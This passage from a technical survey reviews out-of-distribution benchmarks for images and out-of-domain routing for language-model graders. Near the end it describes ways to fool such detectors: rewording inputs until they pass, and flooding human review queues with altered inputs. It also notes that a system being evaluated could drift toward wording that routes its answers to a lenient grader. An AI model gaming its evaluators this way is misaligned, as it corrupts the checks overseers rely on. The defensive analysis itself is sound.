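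The largest test by Zhang and colleagues uses ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, with 45,000 of its validation images as the familiar ones. The near-OOD group combines 49,000 images from the harder ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark with 5,879 from NINCO, a hand-checked collection. The far-OOD group consists of plants, textures and a varied collection of web photographs. With so many known classes, it is hard to say which new categories are close in meaning, so they grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them, which makes near-OOD images harder partly by definition.

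The benchmark also keeps a separate set of outside images for tuning. Earlier studies often tuned detectors on the test images, which inflates the results. In the first version of OpenOOD, some categories in the outside training examples also appeared in the test, so a method trained on those examples could simply learn to recognise those categories.

The table gives AUROC for seven scores that leave the classifier's training unchanged. ASH deletes the weaker activations inside a network and rescales the rest before computing a score.

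| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Largest logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
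| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method won on every benchmark. On ImageNet-1K, tested with the widely used image network ResNet-50, ASH did best. It beat the simplest method, which uses the largest class probability as its score, by more than 10 points on far-OOD images but by only about 2 on near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-10, ASH was nearly 13 points worse than the simplest method on near-OOD images. A developer who chose ASH for a similar task because of its ImageNet results would have done better with the simplest method.

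### Familiar objects in new styles

The standard test counts only ordinary photographs as familiar. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" version that counts blurred and noisy photographs, artistic pictures and newly collected photographs of the known classes as familiar too. A good detector should accept all of these and still reject new categories.

Most methods lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. When the largest probability was used as the score, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. MOS, which sorts the classes into broad groups before choosing among them, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

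Rejecting some of the restyled images would have prevented wrong answers, because the classifier labelled only 54% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary photographs. A developer can check whether the same is true of slangy lease questions by measuring how accurately the router and the law grader handle them.

### Test images in the wrong group

Some images in the outside sets show familiar categories, so the benchmark counts an error when a detector correctly accepts them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) give several examples in *ImageNet-OOD*. One popular test set includes "pastry dough" as a new category, although ImageNet-1K has a class for dough. Another includes "basin", but many of the basin pictures look just like those in ImageNet-1K's "lakeside" class. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph, labeled as an igloo, in both ImageNet's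 validation set and a collection of place images that many studies use as far-OOD data.

NINCO's makers built it in response to this problem, after inspecting samples from 11 popular test sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much the problem matters. It tested 21 detectors on an accurate modern classifier and kept the best result for each test set. The best FPR95 averaged 22.6% over the 11 full sets, but was 12.2% on the pooled samples that NINCO's makers had cleaned. Pooling also changes how much each set counts, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

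### New categories or new styles?

Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, but differences in style between the familiar and outside images can make them look better.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to keep such differences small. They took 31,807 images in 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from, so the known and new images were collected the same way. They removed every class that contains a known class or falls within one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, whose categories overlap messily, and classes that people can't reliably tell apart in a photograph, such as violas and violins.

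They then tested nine scores on 13 networks. The table shows the average AUROC for six of them.

| Score | Ordinary photographs vs general web collection | Ordinary photographs vs ImageNet-OOD | Artistic pictures of known classes vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |
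| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

On the general web collection, ASH beat the largest probability by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH lost this advantage, and the best of the nine scores beat the largest probability by only 0.9 points. When artistic pictures of known classes had to count as familiar, every score fell below 50%. The detectors usually rated a drawing of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of a new one, and the newer scores made this mistake more often than the largest probability did.

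Yang and colleagues checked whether distance from the training data explained the detectors' stronger reaction to the artistic pictures. They compared groups of artistic pictures and new-category photographs at similar distances from ImageNet-1K, as measured by a separate network. Energy, ViM and another recent method, ReAct, still reacted more strongly to the artistic pictures.

The scores showed the same sensitivity when Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. Before the zoom, all the scores ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, but the energy score ranked it above only 84% of those images, and ViM above only 62%.

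The detectors were also tested on networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so the detectors should have no basis for rating one image as more familiar than another. They still tended to flag blurred photographs as unfamiliar and accept noisy ones. Some of their response to style therefore does not come from what the classifier has learned.

Which detector does better also depends on the goal. Some researchers want a detector to flag any input that the classifier gets wrong, including familiar ones. By that standard, the largest probability scored 86.9% on ordinary photographs and ImageNet-OOD, and the largest logit scored 84.1%. The largest logit scored slightly higher at finding new categories, but Yang and colleagues traced this to familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled. The largest logit rated those images as more familiar than the largest probability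 did, and was no better at picking out the new categories. This advantage doesn't help an evaluator that needs to avoid wrong verdicts.

### The hardest current test

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues took their outside images from ImageNet-1K's validation set. Other researchers had recently relabelled that set and left 2,597 images without a class. Two annotators examined each of these again, and a third helped settle disagreements. They identified 655 images that definitely show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

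People also find this task hard. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of the images as belonging to no ImageNet class, but 197 of those contained an object from one of the classes.

Among classifiers trained on ImageNet, the lowest FPR95 on the 655 images was 64.4%. One classifier's lowest rate was 65.0% on these images, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The images are harder than most inputs an evaluator would receive, because a human labeller had mislabelled each one. They are comparable to questions that a careful person has filed under law by mistake.

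AUROC can be similar on two tests even when FPR95 differs widely. That classifier's best AUROC was 84.2% on the new test and 83.3% on the hardest earlier one, but its best FPR95 was 65.0% on the new test and 48.2% on the earlier one.

Vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names, did better once they had names for unfamiliar things as well. A method called NegLabel adds a list of other words and measures how much of the image's total match falls on them:

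S_NegLabel(x) = Σ_other a(x, t) / [Σ_known a(x, t) + Σ_other a(x, t)]

Here a(x, t) is the exponential of the similarity between image x and name t, divided by a temperature. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists on eight models.

| Names of unfamiliar things | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best ordinary score) | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words far from every known class | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each known class, written by a language model | 58.6% |
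| The correct names of the test images | 13.8% |

The last result shows that the models could tell most of these images apart when given the correct names, but nobody would have those names in advance. With the list of close relatives, the best model still accepted 51.3% of the unfamiliar images. A developer of the three-grader router could likewise try listing subjects that border on law, finance and healthcare, such as machine learning and veterinary medicine.

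### Rankings that reverse

De la Jara and colleagues tested in July 2026 whether the best detector on one dataset stays the best on others. They ran seven detectors on 17 familiar datasets with CLIP, a vision-language model, and ran a separate comparison on three such models. These models learned from huge collections of web images, so it is hard to verify that a category was missing from their training, as Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench*. De la Jara and colleagues count an image as unfamiliar if it comes from outside the familiar dataset.

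The table shows FPR95 for four of the seven detectors on five of the datasets. MCM is the largest softmax probability at a high temperature. The averages leave out one dataset whose own images also appeared among the outside ones.

| Familiar data | Largest logit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
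| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 24% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
| Average of 16 datasets | 51.3% | 55.8% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |

Every detector exceeded 80% on at least one dataset. The Mahalanobis distance had the best average but accepted 96% of unfamiliar images when ImageNet-1K was the familiar data. NegLabel was the best of the seven on ImageNet-1K but the worst on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. It chose almost the same list of unfamiliar words for every dataset, and that list suited ImageNet much better than the other datasets.

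Some of the extreme figures may overstate the failures. Many of the datasets shared a pool of outside images, and De la Jara and colleagues didn't remove every image whose category also appeared in the familiar data. But some reversals occurred even when the data stayed the same. When the researchers changed only the vision-language model, the best of five detectors changed in 7 of 13 comparisons.

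A detector that works well on one kind of image can rank inputs backwards on another. *SABRE* (2026), which proposes a system of AI agents for choosing detectors, reports that MCM's AUROC fell from 97.7% on natural images to 31.2% on medical images of tissue, and Energy's fell from 98.5% to 43.6%. Both scored ordinary tissue as more unusual than actual outliers more often than not, although the Mahalanobis distance still performed well. Reversing MCM's score would raise its AUROC to 68.8%, but only a test with known outliers can show that the score needs reversing.

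### Taking the lowest of three percentiles

De la Jara and colleagues proposed the veto described earlier as a remedy. It gives each image the lowest of its percentiles for the original score, level and sharpness, so it doesn't require choosing the best of the three.

Adding more scores can make a detector reject more familiar images. A single score accepts 95% of familiar images if its threshold is at their 5th percentile. If an image had to pass three independent scores with that threshold, only 0.95³ of familiar images, or 86%, would be accepted. To get back to 95%, each threshold must drop to about the 1.7th percentile, so each score catches fewer unfamiliar images than it would alone. The added scores help only if they contain enough new information to make up for those missed images.

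Using level and sharpness cut MCM's FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% on five datasets, weighted so that ImageNet, CIFAR and handwritten digits counted equally. Replacing them with random numbers raised it to 54.1%. With level and sharpness, FPR95 also fell from 40.0% to 21.7% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 68.0% to 32.1% for energy. Among the five scores that used only the known class names, the gap between best and worst shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3, so the initial choice of score mattered much less.

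However, De la Jara and colleagues developed the method on smaller samples of the same five datasets. They then applied it to two other vision-language models without changing its settings. MCM's average FPR95 improved by 14.3 points on one and 8.6 on the other, but five of the ten individual results got worse. Any one of the three percentiles can cause an image to be rejected, so one that is unreliable on a particular dataset can make a good detector perform worse.

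A gentler version moves the original percentile a third of the way towards the lowest one. An image with an original percentile of 60 and a lowest percentile of 3 would get 60 − 57/3, or 41. Across 135 combinations of score, model and dataset, the full veto lowered FPR95 by 5.7 points on average but raised it by 16 points in the worst case. The gentler version lowered it by 1.5 points on average and never raised it by more than about 1 point. De la Jara and colleagues chose the one-third weight after seeing where the full veto failed, so it still needs testing on new data.

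### How training changes the ranking

A classifier's training method can also change which detector suits it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50. The versions all had the same design and were trained on ImageNet, but with different methods.

Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.2%, then declined slightly as better training raised accuracy further. Vaze and colleagues had found a close link between accuracy and detection, but they compared networks of different designs and sizes. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, also pull the features closer together and narrow the range of the largest logits. That leaves more overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

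The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the match between detector and model explained another 21%, far more than the average quality of either. ASH and several similar methods did best or nearly best on the standard model, probably because researchers had developed them on it. Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods that use distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, for classifiers with more elaborate training.

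The largest probability distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifiers labelled correctly with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from familiar ones they mislabelled with only 67.7%. Nearest neighbours scored 89.1% and 84.0% on the same two comparisons. A router that relies on the largest probability would therefore tend to confuse an obscure question of trust law with a question from outside its domains.

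If the best detector depends on a classifier's features, a developer might be able to choose a detector by measuring those features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tested this idea with 22 scores. On convolutional networks, an older type of image network, energy and the largest logit did well on near-OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better on more distant ones. On transformers, a newer type, the best scores often included ViM and others that measure how poorly the main directions of the familiar data describe an input.

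The study then predicted a shortlist of detectors from measurements such as how tightly each class clusters. It fitted the predictor on one convolutional network and applied it to another without using any unfamiliar images from the second. The best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest fixed detector. But the shortlists held about eight of the 22 detectors, so the developer would still have to find the good one. Random shortlists of the same size also beat the fixed detector, though by less. On ImageNet models and transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

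*Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) shows that no adjustment to a score can help in every setting. The paper studies methods that move an input's features towards the known classes and keep the highest familiarity score along the way. These methods can only raise an input's score, but they may raise an unfamiliar input's score more than a familiar one's. If a familiar image goes from 5 to 6 and an unfamiliar one from 4 to 7, the unfamiliar image now scores as more familiar. With the same settings, one such method improved AUROC on validation data but consistently lowered it on the target benchmarks.

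AUROC depends only on how a score orders inputs, so a new score that keeps the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. Suppose instead that the new score reverses the order of two inputs. On a benchmark with only those two, where the input that used to look more familiar is from a known domain and the other is not, AUROC falls from 100% to 0%. Real data is never this extreme, but the example shows why a gain on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a gain on another.

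### What a deployer must retest

A leaderboard can help narrow down which methods to test. A method that does well across many datasets and models is worth testing, but one that does badly even on the benchmark it was developed on probably isn't. The exact ranking and percentages apply only to the data and models in the benchmark. The shortlist should include the classifier's largest class probability, since it takes almost no extra computation and newer scores have often failed to beat it on new categories.

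The developer of the three-grader router should run this test on the router with real questions that are as varied as the examples recommended earlier for training, plus some obscure ones. The developer should report separate results for slang, questions that fit two domains, neighbouring subjects and distant subjects, because a detector could have a good average while accepting nearly every machine-learning question or rejecting most slang. Two people should check the labels separately, because experts often misjudged the ImageNet images.

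The test can be fairly small. If a detector's true FPR95 is p, a random sample of n outside questions estimates it with a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n], which is at most 1/(2√n). The estimate is usually within about 10 points of the true value with 100 outside questions, and within about 5 with 400. That is enough to distinguish a detector with an FPR95 of 20% from one with 65%, but not two that differ by a point or two. De la Jara and colleagues recommend repeating such tests whenever the familiar data or the underlying model changes. For the router, that would include adding a fourth grader or retraining on new questions.

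## Detecting out-of-domain requests in text and language-model routers

Developers of chatbots and voice assistants encountered the router's problem early. Their systems sort each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance or setting a reminder, but users regularly ask for things outside that set. Researchers call recognising those requests out-of-scope intent detection.

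### Supported and unsupported requests

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150, which became a standard test. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and another 1,200 that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Crowd workers wrote both kinds in the same style, so a detector can't separate them by style alone. Out-of-scope requests were hard to collect. Even when prompts were designed to elicit them, only about 69% of the requests workers wrote were out of scope.

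The classifiers sorted supported requests well but missed many unsupported ones. Larson and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on the intents, and it labelled 96.9% of supported requests correctly. With an extra "none" class trained on 100 outside examples, it caught only 40.3% of unsupported requests. Rejecting requests when its largest probability fell below a threshold caught 52.3%. The best system caught 66.0%, but it used 250 outside examples and labelled only 90.9% of supported requests correctly.

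All seven classifiers with a "none" class caught a larger share of unsupported requests when they were trained on half as many supported requests and the same 100 unsupported ones. This fits Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula, in which a larger share of "none" examples raises every input's "none" probability. Adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as "none" examples did not improve BERT's results, probably because they look nothing like requests to an assistant.

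A general-purpose language model needs no training examples for this task. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the list of intents and allowed it to answer "out of scope". It caught 85.6% of the unsupported requests in CLINC150, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they had fine-tuned on the dataset. RoBERTa was more accurate on supported requests, at 96.0% compared with 89.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

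Claude caught more unsupported requests than RoBERTa partly because it rejected requests more readily. The paper's F1 scores, which combine the share of unsupported requests caught with the share of rejections that were correct, imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. If RoBERTa had rejected requests as readily, it would have caught more of the unsupported ones, though the results don't show how many more. Claude was also slower, taking about a second per request compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.

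### Law, finance, healthcare or none

The three graders have a close counterpart in GQR-Bench, a benchmark that Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*. Its known domains are law, finance and healthcare, with about 9,600 training questions each. The test adds 13,457 texts from seven other datasets, which routers may not train on. Five of these datasets consist mainly of posts from research on hateful or offensive language, including one set in Danish and one in Slovak. The other two contain general-knowledge questions and 128 questions about machine learning.

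ID accuracy is the share of familiar questions that the router sends to the correct domain, so a wrong rejection counts as an error. OOD accuracy is the share of outside texts it rejects, averaged over the seven datasets with equal weight. The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × ID × OOD / (ID + OOD)

A router that sorts familiar questions perfectly but never rejects anything has an ordinary average of 50% and a harmonic mean of 0.

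| Router | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Score | Machine-learning questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 95.7% | 88.0% | 91.7 | 46.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 95.7% | 87.9% | 91.6 | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompted | 26.4% | 99.8% | 41.7 | 100% |
| Bag-of-words network, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7 | 93.8% |
| Bag-of-words network, threshold 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% | 82.3 | 84.4% |
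| Embeddings with a trained classifier | 99.4% | 71.2% | 82.9 | 96.9% |
| Embedding similarity | 90.0% | 42.5% | 57.7 | 49.2% |
| Fine-tuned BERT, threshold 0.99 | 99.9% | 19.8% | 33.1 | 0% |

The prompted language models chose between "Law", "Finance", "Health" and "Other", with an instruction to use "Other" for anything not clearly in the first three. The bag-of-words network ignores word order and, like *DOC*, makes a separate yes/no prediction for each domain. It came within four points of the best score and took under 4 milliseconds per question, compared with 63 milliseconds for Llama-3.1-8B.

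BERT used the same yes/no design and the same threshold of 0.99, yet it accepted about 80% of the outside texts. The threshold was stricter for the bag-of-words network, which often gave familiar questions a probability below 0.99, while BERT gave nearly every familiar question a higher one. A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold to reject the same share of familiar questions, which might narrow the gap. But BERT failed on every machine-learning question, which suggests that it learned to tell three datasets apart without learning what makes a question legal, financial or medical.

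The embedding-similarity router compares a question with a few examples from each domain and rejects the question if no example is close enough. A classifier trained on the full set of questions, using embeddings from one of the same models, did much better.

### What the average hides

Llama-3.1-8B rejected an average of 95.0% of texts across the other six outside datasets, but only 59 of the 128 machine-learning questions (46.1%). With so few questions, that rate is uncertain by about 9 points either way, but it is still far below the rest. The OOD accuracy gives each dataset equal weight, so these questions count for a seventh of it. If every text counted equally, they would count for less than 1%, and the model's OOD accuracy would be 95.2% instead of 88.0%.

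This is the most important failure for the three graders. A law grader might misjudge a polite machine-learning question, but it would be unlikely to give a confident 9 to a hateful post in Danish, which is easy to recognise as something other than a request for advice.

By contrast, the classifier trained on embeddings rejected 96.9% of the machine-learning questions and sorted 99.4% of familiar questions correctly, but it caught only 64% of the largest set of hateful posts. A developer who already runs a separate safety filter might prefer it to Llama-3.1-8B despite its lower score. However, it rejected only 59.7% of the general-knowledge questions, while Llama-3.1-8B rejected 90.6%, so neither is better on every kind of ordinary question.

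A safety filter can't replace the router either. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, so it correctly flagged none of the machine-learning questions, which are harmless.

### Changing the prompt

Not all language models share the weakness on machine-learning questions. Šléher, Brach and colleagues tested 22 open-weight models on the same benchmark in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (July 2026), and 18 rejected more than 93% of those questions. The best model overall, Gemma 3 27B, rejected 99.2% and still sent 94.7% of in-domain questions to the right domain.

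Some of the smaller models seemed good at detecting unfamiliar questions only because they rejected nearly everything. Granite 4 Tiny rejected every machine-learning question but routed just 37.3% of familiar questions correctly. Šléher and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the prompt. One version used the programming library DSPy to restate the task in a structured format, and another also included a few worked examples.

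| Model and prompt | Familiar questions routed correctly | Machine-learning questions rejected | General-knowledge questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Tiny, standard | 37.3% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Granite 4 Tiny, structured | 90.9% | 45.3% | 59.5% |
| Mistral 7B, standard | 69.5% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Mistral 7B, with examples | 87.9% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B, standard | 90.4% | 76.6% | 83.8% |
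| Qwen3.5 2B, with examples | 93.8% | 1.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, standard | 92.5% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with examples | 94.5% | 99.2% | 95.1% |

(The paper describes its OOD accuracy as weighted by dataset size, although its printed averages match equal weighting. Results on single datasets avoid the problem.)

Šléher and colleagues conclude that the weaker models recognised the domains but didn't reliably choose one of the allowed labels. That may be true, but the new prompt also made most of these models more likely to accept any question. Only Qwen3.5 9B got better at routing familiar questions without a real loss elsewhere. Qwen3.5 2B gained 3 points on familiar questions but almost stopped rejecting machine-learning ones.

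The choice of examples may be partly responsible. GQR-Bench provides no out-of-domain texts for training, so the worked examples may all have come from the known domains, and a model that sees only such examples might learn that every question has a domain. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports this effect in a small model fine-tuned to call software tools on 14,999 examples, all of which contained a call. When no tool fitted a request, the model tended to call the one closest in topic and invent the missing details. Adding near-miss examples, where the topic matched but the tool couldn't do the job, raised correct refusals from 75.0% to 89.6%, about the same rate as before any fine-tuning.

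### Passing only the doubtful requests to a language model

A router can keep most of the speed of a small classifier by calling a language model only when the classifier seems unsure. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, a small BERT-style classifier first picks an intent. A novelty score then measures how poorly a combination of stored training patterns reproduces the request's features. If the score is above a threshold, an 8-billion-parameter language model receives the request and descriptions of the classifier's top three intents, then either picks one of them or labels the request "out of scope".

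The method's main weakness is that the language model can correct mistakes only on requests that the first stage passes to it. On requests to a fitness-supplement shop's chatbot, the first stage passed on 70% to 96% of the out-of-scope requests, depending on the threshold, and the whole system can't catch more than that share. With a threshold that passed on many requests, the system caught 74.4%, so most of the misses at that setting came from the language model. The first stage also passed on 40% to 88% of the supported requests that the classifier had mislabelled, which gave the language model a chance to correct those errors too.

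Sending every request to the language model didn't improve on moderate routing. On 6,492 real requests to a company's booking system, this gave an F1 score of 0.850, compared with 0.857 for moderate routing. Without fine-tuning, the same change lowered the score from 0.826 to 0.748.

Fine-tuning the language model on familiar requests paired with wrong labels raised the share of out-of-scope requests it caught from 40.3% to 69.8% when it read every request. But about half of the requests it rejected were supported, both before and after fine-tuning.

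For the three graders, the language model could read all three domain descriptions, so its shortlist would always include the correct one. The low-compute first stage would still have to detect that the machine-learning question is out of domain, and BERT's result on GQR-Bench suggests that a classifier's confidence may be unreliable for this.

### Learning when a specialist is a poor fit

A question can sound right for a specialist and still suit it badly. Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, trained a router to notice this from results. Their system chooses among 11 search agents, some general and some specialised in fields such as genomics or patents. They first trained a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters on 56,000 labelled queries. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the router picks an agent, the agent runs the search, and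 the router gets a reward

R = λ R(route) + (1 − λ) R(content)

R(route) mainly measures whether the chosen agent matches the topic, and R(content) is a language model's rating of what the agent found. The weight λ is above one half, so the topic match counts for more than the content rating.

One test query was a request for a structural analysis of a protein, identified by its entry in a public database. Two prompted language models, Amazon Nova Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, sent it to the genomics agent, apparently because of the word "protein". The trained router sent it to the academic agent, which searches the literature where such analyses appear.

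On queries like this, the trained router scored 0.918 on NDCG@10, a measure of search quality, compared with 0.539 for Nova Lite and 0.490 for Haiku. Over all queries, the scores were 0.771, 0.594 and 0.552. NDCG@10 adds up the relevance of the first ten results, giving less weight to later ones, and divides by the total those results would get in the best possible order. As Kondapalli and colleagues compute it, ten barely relevant results score a perfect 1, and a search that finds nothing relevant scores 0. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from searches that found nothing useful. Those are real failures, but the scores are a poor measure of how good the successful searches were.

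The paper also labels this group as queries that the trained router redirected, which would favour that router. It doesn't give the same model's search quality before reinforcement learning, so some of the gain could come from the first stage of training. The idea is still attractive for evaluators, because topic alone can't reveal that a grader performs badly on part of its own subject. But an evaluator would need trusted verdicts to supply the reward, and Wu and Lu's reward-model router had none.

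### Leading models and near misses

The leading models of 2025 were good at refusing requests that were plainly off topic. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) set up 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments, by describing each job and its limits in the model's system prompt. It then tested them with 3,351 exam questions unrelated to those jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.9% of these questions, GPT-5 98.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 95.1%, and each accepted at least 94% of the requests that fit the assistant's job. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, refused only 7.9% of the off-topic questions.

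Stronger models released since then probably do at least as well on such questions. But this test is easy because exam questions are very different from appointment requests, and GPT-5 did much worse when the questions were disguised.

Choosing a software tool is a similar decision, but the results are less reassuring. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant, top-tier models refrained from calling one in only 80.2% of cases.

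Language models wrongly call an irrelevant tool far more often when it resembles the right one. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the tool was a random one, the models wrongly called it in at most 0.16% of cases. The error rate rose to between 10.5% and 41.9% when the tool almost fit the request. For example, a user asks whether a game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games by title and region. The error rate reached 90.4% when the request included more details that matched the tool's input fields.

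The matching fields were a large part of the cause. Replacing one field with another that the request didn't fill cut wrong calls by 58% for one model and 83% for another, even though the tool was just as useless as before. A router could make a similar mistake with the machine-learning question, which is about how large a penalty should be after a violation, because law questions often have the same form. The models tested were small, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest ones. A test with randomly chosen outside questions would have missed the problem in any of the models tested.

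### Wording the domains and the "none" option

A language-model router's domains are defined in text, so a developer can change them without retraining. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the CLINC150 intents, it scored 0% on the other half because it had no outputs for them. Claude scored about 94% on either half when given that half's list of intents. Defining domains in text also means that small changes in wording can move the boundary between a domain and "none".

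*Adaptive Minds* (2025) describes a router whose domain boundaries were too tight. It chose the right specialist for 59 of 60 handwritten queries that contained obvious domain words, but for only 23 of 100 ordinary questions meant for a specialist in database queries and 1 of 100 requests meant for a specialist in calling software functions. Most of the misrouted requests went to the general model. A request to find a flight, for instance, doesn't mention functions. Similarly, a router that relies on legal vocabulary could easily reject "he won't give my deposit back", even though it raises a legal question.

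The same added instruction can help one model and harm another. Lei and colleagues followed each request with a sentence telling the model to go back to its standing instructions. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions from 69.7% to 98.4%, and the model still accepted 98.3% of proper requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite already refused 98.9% of off-topic questions without the sentence, and adding it cut the model's acceptance of proper requests from 96.7% to 56.6%.

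In *ADAPT*, Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026) describe a router that scores how well a question matches each specialist's description, and sends the question to a general service if the best score isn't far enough above the median. They argue against giving such a router a competing description of "everything else", because it would have to cover banking, travel, small talk and anything else users might bring up, and would need rewriting whenever users' interests changed.

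The right threshold for that gap depends on the number of specialists. Srun and colleagues set one that let through about 10% of off-topic questions with three specialists, then kept it as they added more. With 14 specialists, it let through between 34% and 68%, depending on the scoring model. A rough calculation shows why. If each description has the same independent chance of matching an off-topic question by accident, and three of them together produce a false match 10% of the time, then 14 produce one with probability

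1 − 0.9^(14/3) ≈ 0.39

Their remedy is a threshold that grows with the number of specialists K:

T(K) = c₀ + c₁ ln K

The threshold's two constants were fitted on off-topic questions with three to eight specialists. With 14 specialists, the threshold let through only 6% to 28% of off-topic questions, and the share of on-topic questions reaching the right specialist fell by 1 to 5 points. Prompted language models have no such threshold to adjust, and some struggled with the longer list. Llama-3.1-8B could answer that no description fitted, but with 14 specialists it did so for only 26% of off-topic questions.

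A developer should therefore retest the router whenever they change the prompt or add a fourth grader. The test should include law questions without legal words, like the one about the deposit.

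## Inputs altered or disguised to look familiar

Tests on natural questions, however varied, measure how often a detector errs on inputs that nobody designed to fool it, but an adversary can search for the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-learning questions, and a user keeps rewording one until it gets through. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 50 wordings succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A user who knows how the detector works would probably need fewer attempts.

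Disguised inputs can also come from the AI system being evaluated. Wu and Lu's router reads the candidate responses as well as the prompt, so a system trained to get high scores under such a router could drift towards wording that sends its answers to a lenient grader, even if nobody intended this.

### Getting accepted and getting rejected

Early work on attacks against detectors mostly considered outside inputs altered so that the detector accepts them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, added the opposite case, a familiar input altered so that the detector rejects it. In their example, a driving system might accept an altered picture of a mailbox and treat it as a stop sign, or reject an altered stop sign and fail to stop. They define a detector's error under attack as

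½ [E_in max_δ 1(x + δ is rejected) + E_out max_δ 1(x + δ is accepted)]

Here δ is any change that leaves the meaning of x the same, and 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. E_in is the average over familiar inputs, and E_out is the average over outside inputs. Because of the maximum, one successful change counts as a failure, even if the detector handles every other version of the input correctly.

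The second kind of attack can overwhelm the reviewers when an evaluator sends rejected inputs to people. Suppose the detector flags 80 questions a day, 30 of which are out-of-domain, and the reviewers can read 100. Someone then submits 400 law questions altered to look strange, and the detector flags 300 of them. The queue now holds 380 questions. If the reviewers pick 100 at random, they will see only about eight of the 30 out-of-domain questions.

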